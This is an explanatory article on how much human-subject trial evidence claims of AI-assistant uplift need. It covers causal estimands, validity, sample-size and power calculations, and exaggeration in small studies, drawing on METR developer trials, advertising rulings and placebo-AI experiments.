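# How much human-subject evidence should back claims that an AI assistant helps

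## What the claim that an assistant helps asserts

An AI assistant is an AI system that a person uses while doing a task, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. The companies that sell assistants, and many of the researchers and officials who write about them, say that assistants help people work faster, make fewer mistakes, or get better at catching the errors of other AI systems. The most direct way to test such a claim is to randomly assign some people in a group to use the assistant and compare their performance with that of the rest. AI researchers borrowed this design, called a randomized controlled trial (RCT), from medicine and the social sciences, and they often call such a trial a human uplift study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run these studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues note that the name is a misnomer because access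 to AI does not always improve performance.

An ordinary claim such as "this assistant makes support staff faster" is too vague to test. A researcher would first need to know which staff it covers, such as new hires or people with ten years on the phones, and which tickets, such as password resets or billing disputes. The researcher would also need to know whether the comparison is with the same staff using no help, the help pages they use now, or last year's assistant. Speed could mean the minutes until the agent closes the ticket or until the customer's problem is solved, and the gain could last a week or a year. The claim also needs to identify the model version, since the vendor may replace it next month.

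The size of a reported gain can depend heavily on what the assistant is compared with and what is measured. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Reporting this as "1.8 times faster with AI" would mislead, because everyone in the pilot had AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI to quickly build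 things they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to build, such as an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one.

In drug trials, a treatment effect with all its parts specified is called an estimand. Under *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, a company should specify these parts before the trial starts: the treatment and the alternative to it, the population of patients, the variable to measure on each patient, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. A testable claim about a support-desk assistant might be that giving first-year agents who handle billing tickets access to version 2 of the assistant, in addition to the usual help pages, lowers their average time to resolve a ticket over three months, compared with the help pages alone.

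### The effect of having the assistant

Suppose an agent called Ana resolves a ticket in ten minutes with the assistant. Whether the assistant helped depends on how long she would have taken on the same ticket without it, which nobody can observe because she has already resolved it.

The causal effect of access to the assistant on person $i$ is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, where $Y_i(1)$ is the time the person takes with access and $Y_i(0)$ is the time the same person would take without it. Only one of these times can be observed for each person. The average effect is the mean of these differences over everyone the claim covers. FDA's guidance likewise defines a drug's effect by comparison with "what would have happened to the same subjects under alternative treatment."

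Random assignment gets around this for groups, though not for Ana. If only chance decides who gets the assistant, the people with and without it are alike, on average, in everything that was true beforehand, including skill, patience, the difficulty of their tickets, and anything nobody recorded. The average in the control arm (an arm is one of the groups in a trial) is then a fair estimate of what the other arm would have averaged without the assistant. Any particular assignment can still produce unbalanced groups, but statistical methods can estimate how large the resulting error is likely to be.

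Random assignment gives agents access to the assistant, but some may never use it. Suppose the assistant saves three minutes a ticket for agents who open it, and a third of those with access never do. The average effect of access is then two minutes a ticket, which is the figure a manager needs when deciding whether to buy licences for the whole floor. To estimate it, researchers compare all agents by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the assistant. Clinical trialists call this rule intention to treat. Dropping the agents who never opened the tool would make the groups less comparable, because those who did open it may already have been keener or quicker.

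The cheaper ways of checking whether an assistant helps all use a substitute for how people would have done without it. A before-and-after comparison uses their past performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this goes wrong. Over an eight-week coding study, people improve from practice alone. A new model comes out halfway through, and participants start using it on their own. Or a company gives the assistant to its weakest performers and sees them improve, but some had just had a bad month and would have drifted back towards their usual level anyway (regression to the mean).

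Comparing users with non-users fills the gap with different people. The trouble is visible if one writes the comparison out, with $E$ for an average, $U$ for users and $N$ for non-users:

$$E[Y(1)\mid U]-E[Y(0)\mid N]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid U]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid U]-E[Y(0)\mid N]\big)$$

The left side is the gap a company sees in its records. On the right, the first term is the real effect on the users, and the bracket is the difference that would exist between the two groups if neither had the assistant. If the people who volunteer to try new tools already take 10 minutes a ticket and their colleagues take 14, a useless assistant will appear to save four minutes a ticket.

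Economists have better versions of this comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared the change at firms that had adopted the tools with the change over the same period at firms that had not, so fixed differences between firms cancel out. The result still depends on the assumption that the firms would have changed in parallel if none had adopted the tools, which random assignment would make unnecessary.

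Some claims that an assistant helps rest on users' own reports. Microsoft advertised its Copilot assistant with the line that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods of use. The figures came from 885 business users who rated their agreement on a five-point scale. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found in *Case No. 7390* (2025) that the survey showed perceived productivity and could not support the objective claim readers would take from the line, even with the word "say" in it. Microsoft argued that users have to perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the work went any faster. Microsoft disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

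People can be wrong even about whether an AI assistant sped them up or slowed them down. In METR's early-2025 trial with experienced open-source developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet they thought it had sped them up, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. Surveys are inexpensive and broad, and METR defends them as a complement to trials, but it is hard to see how they could replace a trial.

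### Four questions to ask of any trial

Even if the vendor has run a proper trial and the agents with the assistant were faster, a reader should still ask whether the difference is larger than chance would produce (statistical conclusion validity), whether the assistant caused it (internal validity), whether the measure captures the benefit the vendor claims (construct validity), and whether the result carries over to other people and places (external validity). These four categories come from a 2002 book by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Kelly and colleagues based their guidelines for AI trials on them.

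In a hypothetical trial, four of eight support agents are chosen at random to have an assistant. Those four average 9, 10, 11 and 14 minutes a ticket, and the other four average 12, 13, 15 and 16. The group means are 11 and 14, so the effect size in the task's own units is three minutes. Dividing this by the standard deviation within each group, about two minutes, gives a Cohen's d of 1.5. This standardized effect size lets readers compare the result with studies that measured something other than minutes.

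The draw alone could have produced a gap of three minutes. If the assistant does nothing, each agent would have had the same time in either group. There are 70 ways to pick four agents out of eight, and eight of them give a gap of at least three minutes in one direction or the other. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, is therefore 8/70, or 0.11. People often misread it as the probability that the assistant has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this trial has a null result.

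The assistant may still work. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the usual formula, runs from about half a minute slower to six and a half minutes faster. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A saving of six minutes fits these data just as well as no saving. The trial has little statistical power, so it would probably miss a real effect of moderate size. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold, p below 0.005, for new claims about what AI does for people, since early studies in a young field set precedents. A trial with eight agents could not meet that threshold by this method, because even if everyone with the assistant had beaten everyone without it, p would be two in 70, or about 0.03.

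It is also common to make the opposite mistake and treat a statistically significant effect as one that matters. With enough tickets, a saving of two seconds will be highly statistically significant even though customers won't notice it.

Real trials often produce wide intervals. METR's first trial estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both follow-up intervals include zero as well as time savings large enough to matter to an employer.

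METR has very little confidence in these later numbers because of problems with internal and external validity. Developers proposed tasks, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This weakens internal validity, because the finished tasks in the two arms no longer differ by chance alone. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Holding back tasks before randomization keeps the comparison fair for the remaining tasks, but it weakens external validity because those tasks are no longer typical of the developers' work. Other developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

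A well-run trial can still measure the wrong thing. Support staff can spend fewer minutes per ticket by closing tickets early, but the customers then write in again. Chen and Stratton found something similar on a large scale. They report that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software. With AI agents, which carry out longer stretches of work on their own, reviews of the new code took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Whether those tools "make developers faster" depends on whether the measure includes the time spent on review and revision. More data would not help here, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

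### Test scores, and the decisions that need more

Developers usually describe a new model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that the model solves alone. Rerunning a benchmark on a new model costs much less than recruiting people for a new trial, but the score can't show whether the model helps people, because a benchmark has no control group. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly may not help someone who would have got 95% right without it. The score also doesn't measure how well people decide what to ask, mention the details that matter, and notice wrong answers. In a trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues, chatbots that did well on their own did not help members of the public do better than a control group.

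Benchmark scores can be misleading even about what a model does by itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index.

People still have to make decisions that depend on whether an assistant helps, such as whether to release a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether using it would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company. This is a claim about help to a particular group of people, and METR assessed it mainly from the model's performance on long, difficult tasks, with ten business days of access for testing. Claims about dangerous uses have the same form, except that the help is harmful. For example, developers want to know whether a novice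 with the model gets further towards a biological weapon than a novice with a search engine.

Buyers face the question whenever a vendor quotes a percentage. The National Advertising Division applies a "reasonable basis" standard to such advertising, and the amount of evidence required depends partly on how easy it is to get and on the consequences if the claim is false. Legislators rely on evaluations too. The EU's AI Act requires them for frontier models, and laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations. But Paskov and colleagues observe that the methods in use mostly compare AI systems with one another and often fail to measure what happens to users.

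The last decision is whether to rely on AI to supervise AI. As models produce work that is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided, developers want to give the checkers an assistant. The claim that the assistant helps means that a person using it finds more faults in another system's work than the same person would alone. An assistant that made checkers faster and more confident, but no more accurate, would do well in a satisfaction survey even though the checkers still missed as many faults.

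## How many participants a study needs

The hypothetical trial with eight support agents could not distinguish a saving of three minutes per ticket from chance. A larger trial might have done so, and researchers can estimate how many participants they need before they recruit anyone.

### The sample for two arms

Suppose $n$ people each resolve one ticket with the assistant and another $n$ each resolve one without it, and that times vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both arms. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, which is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true effect. At the 5% level, researchers call the difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because 80% of estimates land above a point 0.84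 standard errors below the truth. The true effect is $d\sigma$, where $d$ is Cohen's d, so

$$d\sigma=(z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

With 1.96 and 0.84 for the two z-values, the top of the fraction is 15.7. An effect of half a standard deviation then requires about 63 people per arm, and an effect of 0.2 requires 393. Because $d$ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample. Lakens (2014) gives 64 per arm for $d = 0.5$, one more person because a t-test accounts for having to estimate $\sigma$ from the same data. Raising the power to 99% for the same effect would require 148 per arm.

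Some tasks have no time or score, only success or failure. Say 5% of novices complete a laboratory procedure without an assistant and 10% complete it with one. The variance of a single success-or-failure result is $p(1-p)$, so the formula becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.1375}{0.0025}\approx 430$$

Doubling a success rate from 5% to 10% means only five more people succeed in an arm of 100. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of novices in a laboratory, had arms of 76 and 77. A trial of that size would detect this doubling only about 22% of the time.

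A stricter significance level raises all these numbers. At 0.005 the first z-value is 2.81, so $(2.81+0.84)^2$ is about 13.3, compared with 7.85 at the 5% level. The same power therefore requires 70% more people, which is 107 per arm for $d = 0.5$ and 666 for $d = 0.2$. Kelly and colleagues, who favour this level for new claims, advise researchers without good earlier estimates to plan for an effect between 0.3 and 0.4. For that range the formula gives 167 to 296 people per arm, and roughly four times as many are needed to test whether the effect differs between groups.

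### Where the expected effect comes from

The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows yet. Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Argus* that researchers have to guess this size to plan the experiment that will measure it. Replications are rare in human-computer interaction (HCI) research, so there are few earlier estimates to borrow, and researchers often fall back on rules of thumb such as "at least 12 participants". Twelve people in two arms of six give 80% power only if $d$ is about 1.8 or larger, and the effect in the eight-agent example is smaller than that.

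If researchers overestimate an effect, they can recruit too few participants to detect it reliably. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how well people check an AI system's answers, used simulations to estimate that 106 participants would give 90% power. This assumed that a set of research guidelines would help people get four more questions right out of 48. If the guidelines helped them get only two more right, 106 participants would give about 37% power, and reaching 90% would take about 424.

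In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn that small pilot studies, which could replace the guess with data, attract attention when their results look exciting, and that such results usually overestimate the effect. They are also wary of the main alternative, planning for the smallest effect that matters, because the true effect may be smaller still and the study will then probably miss it. This second worry seems less serious if the study is meant to inform a decision. For example, a manager who needs an assistant to save a minute per ticket loses little by failing to detect a saving of ten seconds.

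### Many tasks from few people

A vendor might report that its trial covered 2,000 tickets. If 40 agents resolved 50 tickets each, and the vendor randomly assigned agents rather than individual tickets to the two arms, the trial provides much less evidence than 2,000 independent tickets would. An agent who is fast on one ticket is usually fast on the others, so an agent's fiftieth ticket adds little information about the assistant beyond the first 49.

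To see how much smaller, suppose that agents' typical times vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and that each agent's own tickets vary around that typical time with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The share of the total variance that lies between people is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. Here it is $9/(9+36)$, or 0.2. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give the spread of people's averages when each person does several trials. Dividing its square by the number of people, $N$, gives the variance of one arm's average:

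$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{Nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of tickets per agent, and $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations between and within agents. The term in square brackets is the design effect. With 50 tickets per agent, it is $1+49\times0.2$, or 10.8, so the 1,000 tickets in each arm provide about as much information as 93 tickets from 93 different agents.

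An analyst who treats the tickets as independent will make the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10.8}$, or about 3.3. If the assistant has no effect, the analyst will still find a statistically significant difference about 55% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. Collecting more tickets from the same 20 agents barely helps, because even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 100 independent tickets. Spreading the same 1,000 tickets over 40 agents, with 25 each, would make them equivalent to 172 independent tickets.

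Researchers can get more out of the same people by randomizing tasks, so that each person does some with the assistant and some without. Each person's general speed then cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the variation between that person's own tasks, $\sigma$, and the variation in how much the assistant helps different people, $\tau$. If a person does $m$ tasks, half in each condition, each half has an average with variance $2\sigma^2/m$, and the difference between the halves has variance $4\sigma^2/m$. Averaged over $N$ people, the estimated effect has variance

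$$\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{Nm}$$

In a trial with 20 agents handling 50 tickets each, $\sigma = 6$ minutes and $\tau = 2$ minutes, the variance is $0.20+0.144=0.344$. The standard error is therefore 0.59 minutes, and the trial has 80% power to detect a saving of about 1.6 minutes. If researchers instead split the 20 agents into two arms of ten, the saving would have to be about 3.9 minutes for the same power.

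The first term of the formula stays the same no matter how many tickets each agent resolves. Doubling the tickets per agent lowers the standard error from 0.59 to 0.52, while doubling the number of agents lowers it to 0.41. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018), a comparison of research traditions in psychology, reaches the same general conclusion that adding people increases power more than adding trials does.

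*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which used this design with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers forecast how long each task would take without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. Adjusting for these forecasts removed much of the variation between easy and hard tasks. If a forecast explains half the variance in task times, the second term of the formula halves.

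Whether the first term belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. If the claim is about these 16 developers on tasks like these, the relevant uncertainty comes from the coin flips, and Becker and colleagues calculated their main interval on that basis. For a claim about experienced developers in general, the 16 are also a sample. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers and then tasks within each developer, the interval became somewhat wider. The main interval's lower end is a 2% slowdown, so a little widening could make it include zero.

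The size of $\tau$ for coding assistants is still unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used a model to estimate a separate effect of AI for each developer in METR's follow-up trial. The average was a 7% speed-up and the largest estimated for any developer was 25%, but TFD gave no margins of error.

When METR randomized which tasks developers could use AI for, developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR has considered instead assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would ease the problem, but the trial would have less power, and METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part.

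### What low power does to significant results

Gelman and Carlin argue that it is a mistake to find a significant result from a small study especially impressive, as people often do because the effect showed up despite the odds. If many teams test an assistant whose true effect is $d = 0.2$, each with 50 people per arm, the standard error is 0.2, so an estimate has to exceed 0.39 in either direction to be significant. A team whose estimate is exactly right will report a null result. Every team with a significant result will have overestimated the size of the effect by a factor of about two or more, and a few of them will have found that the assistant does harm.

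Gelman and Carlin call these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. The figures below come from their formulas for a true effect of 0.2, assuming normally distributed estimates.

| People per arm | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 1.07 | 5.3 times | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.76 | 3.8 times | 5% |
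| 50 | 17% | 0.50 | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.37 | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 200 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 times | under 0.01% |
| 393 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.1 times | practically none |

A large sample can still be far too small for its question. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of nearly 3,000 people, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that the true difference was very unlikely to exceed one point. If it were 0.3 points, a statistically significant result from this study would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference 25-fold on average.

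The same calculation applies to METR's first trial. Its interval, a slowdown of 2% to 39%, implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale that Becker and colleagues used. If the true slowdown were 5%, a trial this precise would reach significance about one time in ten, and the significant estimates would average about 20%. The reported 19% could therefore easily have come from a much smaller slowdown.

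There is some evidence that this happens across whole fields. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, analysed 431 statistical tests from a body of 146 studies of how people use security tools. Many of the tests had low power, and those tests tended to report larger effects. This could be partly because researchers who expect a large effect have good reason to run a small study. But Groß also found signs of publication bias. If every team published whatever it found, chance overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but publication bias leaves too many overestimates in the literature.

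*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's approach, instead recommends testing against a minimum effect and reporting the smallest estimate that would have been significant. That estimate is 0.39 in the example with 50 people per arm, and a reader can calculate it without guessing the true effect. Avoiding the guess matters because a sceptic can make almost any result look exaggerated by assuming a small enough effect. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman recommends the Type S and Type M calculations to other researchers but says he wouldn't typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarize data by statistical significance.

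For trials of assistants, sign errors are probably less of a worry than exaggerated effects, since sign errors are rare unless power is around 10% or lower. Exaggeration starts at much higher power, and it matters to anyone who uses the reported percentage in a budget or forecast.

### What a null result can show

A reader can tell whether an assistant is useless or the trial was too small by comparing the confidence interval with the smallest benefit or harm that would change the decision.

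Suppose a manager calculates that licences for the assistant pay for themselves if it saves at least one minute per ticket. In the trial with 20 agents and 50 tickets each, the average saving is 0.8 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 minutes slower to 2 minutes faster. This null result is consistent with no benefit, but also with a saving of 1.5 minutes, which would easily justify the purchase. The manager needs more data or has to decide on other grounds.

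If the interval had run from 0.4 minutes slower to 0.6 minutes faster, the result would also be null, but it would be conclusive, because every saving in that range is too small to pay for the licences.

An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The researcher chooses a margin, here one minute either way, and runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the assistant saves a minute or more and one against the hypothesis that it adds a minute or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that any difference is smaller than the margin. The same conclusion follows if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering such tests when researchers expect little or no effect.

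Showing that an effect is negligible, meaning smaller than a chosen margin, takes about as many people as detecting an effect the size of that margin. With the same variation as before and 50 tickets per agent, a trial needs about 54 agents for 80% power to detect a saving of one minute. If the assistant makes no difference, the trial needs about 59 agents for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than one minute in either direction. With a margin of half a minute, it needs about 236.

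A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new version is worse by more than a set margin. Suppose the vendor offers a cheaper version of the assistant, and the manager will accept it if tickets take no more than half a minute longer than with the current one. The cheaper version passes if the slow end of the 95% interval is below half a minute. An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 minutes slower would pass, even though the cheaper version is then statistically significantly slower, because the manager accepts a loss that small. The manager has to set the margin before seeing the data, since anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that lets it pass.

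Sample size matters most when the developer of a model hopes for a null result, as in a trial of whether the model helps novices with a dangerous task. A small trial makes a null result more likely whether or not the model helps. If 5% of the novices succeeded in each of two arms of about 76, the confidence interval for the difference would extend roughly seven percentage points either way. Despite the lack of an observed difference, a rise from 5% to almost 12% would still be possible.

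### When a small sample is enough

A small trial can be convincing if it tests a claim of a large enough effect. The developers in METR's first trial had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, which is more than five standard errors from the trial's estimate. In an account of how it presented the result, METR (2025) notes that the evidence that developers overestimated the speed-up is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Sixteen developers were enough to refute the forecast for this group and these tasks, but the size of the slowdown remained very uncertain.

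Detecting a large effect also takes few people. For an effect of $d = 1.5$, the formula gives seven people per arm, and a t-test needs eight or nine. But the reason to expect such a large effect has to come from outside the study. A trial with eight people per arm can reach significance only if the estimate is large, so a large estimate is no evidence that the sample was big enough.

The most serious defence of small samples comes from psychologists who study perception and memory, who often test a few people many times. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that larger samples will not make up for psychology's weak measurement. Baker and colleagues provide some support. They reanalysed eight datasets and found that in every one, a person's own results varied more from trial to trial than people varied from one another. In a reaction-time task, eight people with more than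 50 trials each gave about the same statistical power as more than 20 people with fewer than ten trials each. In a gambling task, increasing the trials per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 added little.

This defence works when $\tau$ is small, and *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* gives a reason it might be. In many basic tasks, everyone's true effect probably goes in the same direction. For example, everyone plausibly names the ink colour of a word faster when the word matches the colour. If the average effect is small and nobody's effect is negative, the effect cannot differ much between people.

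AI assistants probably don't meet that condition. If the effects follow a normal distribution with the average saving of 1.5 minutes and $\tau$ of 2 minutes used earlier, about 23% of agents would be slower with the assistant. In METR's first trial, 75% of the developers had an estimated slowdown, although the individual estimates are noisy because each developer did only about 15 tasks. A trial with a handful of people and hundreds of tasks can show precisely what an assistant does for those people, but not whether a typical user would benefit.

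Some studies aim to describe how people use a system, such as where they get stuck or which wrong answers they accept, rather than to estimate an average. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which discusses how to observe people following a laboratory protocol, notes that the usual rules about statistical power apply less strictly to such descriptive work. It adds that this doesn't make small studies sufficient, because a larger one is more likely to capture important interactions between people and the AI system.

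If a problem affects a proportion $p$ of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ participants is $1-(1-p)^n$. Twelve participants give a 72% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in ten. For a problem that affects one user in a hundred, the chance is 11%, and raising it to 95% would take 299 participants.

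## Novelty, expectations and learning over time

The sample-size formulas assume that an assistant's effect is fixed. But the effect may be quite different on an agent's sixtieth day with the assistant than on her first, and many trials measure only the first day.

People often use a tool more, or put more effort into it, because it is new. This novelty effect fades, so a one-session study tends to overstate the lasting benefit. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with two touch devices, in which users' ratings of attractiveness and pleasure depended largely on how novel a device seemed.

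Unfamiliarity biases a study in the opposite direction. New users don't yet know which tasks suit the assistant or how to ask for what they need, so a single session may not show a benefit that comes with practice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably gain little from generative AI but might succeed after six months of learning about it.

Users' beliefs about an assistant can also change how hard they work and how they rate the result. This expectancy effect usually makes the assistant look more helpful than it is, because most people expect AI to help, but users who expect it to fail could bias a study the other way.

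People who hand work to an assistant may also lose skills, or never acquire them. A study that tests people only while they have the assistant cannot detect this, so it overstates the benefit to anyone who will sometimes have to work alone.

### How an effect can change over weeks

Suppose that an assistant's lasting effect is to save $L$ minutes per ticket. At first, novelty adds $a$ minutes to the saving and unfamiliarity takes away $b$ minutes. If both fade steadily, the saving after $t$ weeks is

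$$S(t)=L+a\,2^{-t/h_a}-b\,2^{-t/h_b}$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the numbers of weeks that novelty and unfamiliarity take to halve. The first three rows below come from this formula with invented values, and the others are simple examples of expectation and reliance. All figures are minutes saved per ticket.

| Situation | Day 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
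| Users learn to use the assistant | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Novelty wears off fast, users learn slowly | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Useless assistant that users believe in | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Growing reliance, tickets with the assistant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Growing reliance, tickets without it | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

If novelty is wearing off, the saving measured in a one-day trial is three times the lasting benefit. If users are still learning, a manager relying on the same trial will reject an assistant that would eventually save almost two minutes a ticket. When novelty fades faster than users learn, the saving falls by more than half and then recovers, so a researcher who measures only on day 1 and in week 12 will think little has changed. A useless assistant can produce a small saving on the first day, and probably much better ratings. If agents grow more reliant on the assistant, even a year-long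 trial could miss the loss if they never had to work without it.

Relying on the assistant may still be worthwhile in this example. At the week-12 figures, agents benefit overall if they have the assistant for more than three in eight tickets. But this calculation counts every ticket equally, and those agents must handle alone may be the hard ones on which the assistant fails.

Detecting a change in an effect usually takes more people than detecting the effect. If $r$ is the correlation between a person's results at two times, the change in those results has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. To detect a change of $c$ standard deviations in the assistant's effect, a trial needs

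$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})^2\cdot 2(1-r)}{c^2}$$

people per arm. With 80% power, detecting that an effect of half a standard deviation has since halved takes about 251 per arm if $r$ is 0.5, or 100 if $r$ is 0.8, compared with 63 for the original effect.

### When people only believe they have AI help

Medical researchers separate a drug's effect from the effect of patients' expectations by giving some patients a placebo. Kosch and colleagues similarly used a sham AI system. In their first experiment, 255 people solved the same 20 word puzzles online. One group believed that an AI system was reading their stress levels through the webcam and choosing puzzles to suit, and another believed that the system was adjusting the difficulty to their errors. The control group expected no adjustment.

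People who thought the system responded to their errors expected to do better than the control group, and still rated their performance more highly afterwards. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, compared with 70.6% in the control group. People told the webcam story did not have significantly higher expectations in this experiment, and they solved 67.6%.

In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it, and half started with each. They expected to solve about 24 with the system and 21 without. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without, but still rated their performance higher with the sham. Kosch and colleagues calculate that the data favour no difference in performance by 7.7 to 1. However, their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about five percentage points worse with the sham to six points better, so a modest effect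 is still possible.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) reported that a sham AI system affected performance in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters they had seen. They did this 400 times, half of them with the sham system, which supposedly measured their stress through electrodes on their fingers and adapted the pace to it. One group read that the system had improved people's performance, and the other read that it had made performance worse and was unreliable. Both groups expected to do better with it. Participants averaged 604 milliseconds per response with the system on and 611 without it, and got 90.07% right instead of 89.35%.

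This is weaker evidence than it looks. The regression accounted for differences between people in overall speed, but not in how much the sham affected them, so its margin of error leaves out the variation written as $\tau$ in the earlier formulas. The reported effect size of 0.12 implies that individual differences between the two conditions had a standard deviation of about 58 milliseconds. With 58 people in this analysis, the standard error of the average difference is almost 8 milliseconds, which is larger than the difference itself. The effect was also no weaker among people who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, which does not fit well with an explanation based on expectations. Only 27 of the 64 participants had fully believed in it.

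Practice sped participants up more than the sham did. They were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Half of them started with the sham and half without it, so practice did not favour either condition. If everyone had started without the sham, practice would have made the sham look about four times as effective.

Kloft and colleagues then repeated part of the study online with 90 people, all of whom read the negative description. They still expected to be faster and to perform better with AI. Those who had to pass a comprehension check first no longer expected to give more correct answers with AI, so a careful warning had some effect. The replication did not measure actual performance.

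A later experiment, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), used a more familiar task, clicking on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The 28 students were told in one condition that software would predict and correct their movements, and in another that it would also use signals from a sensor under their other hand. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the system more believable. The students expected to do better with both sham systems, but their speed, accuracy, workload and usability ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

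Welsch, one of Kloft's co-authors, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies in the field may have favoured AI systems. This seems likely for studies that rely on ratings. Expectations are a less convincing explanation for large measured gains, since the one positive performance result here is a speed-up of about 1%. But these tasks take seconds and leave little room for extra effort. Believing in the tool might matter more when people have to decide whether to persist with a difficult problem for an afternoon, which nobody in these experiments had to do.

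### Why participants usually know what they are getting

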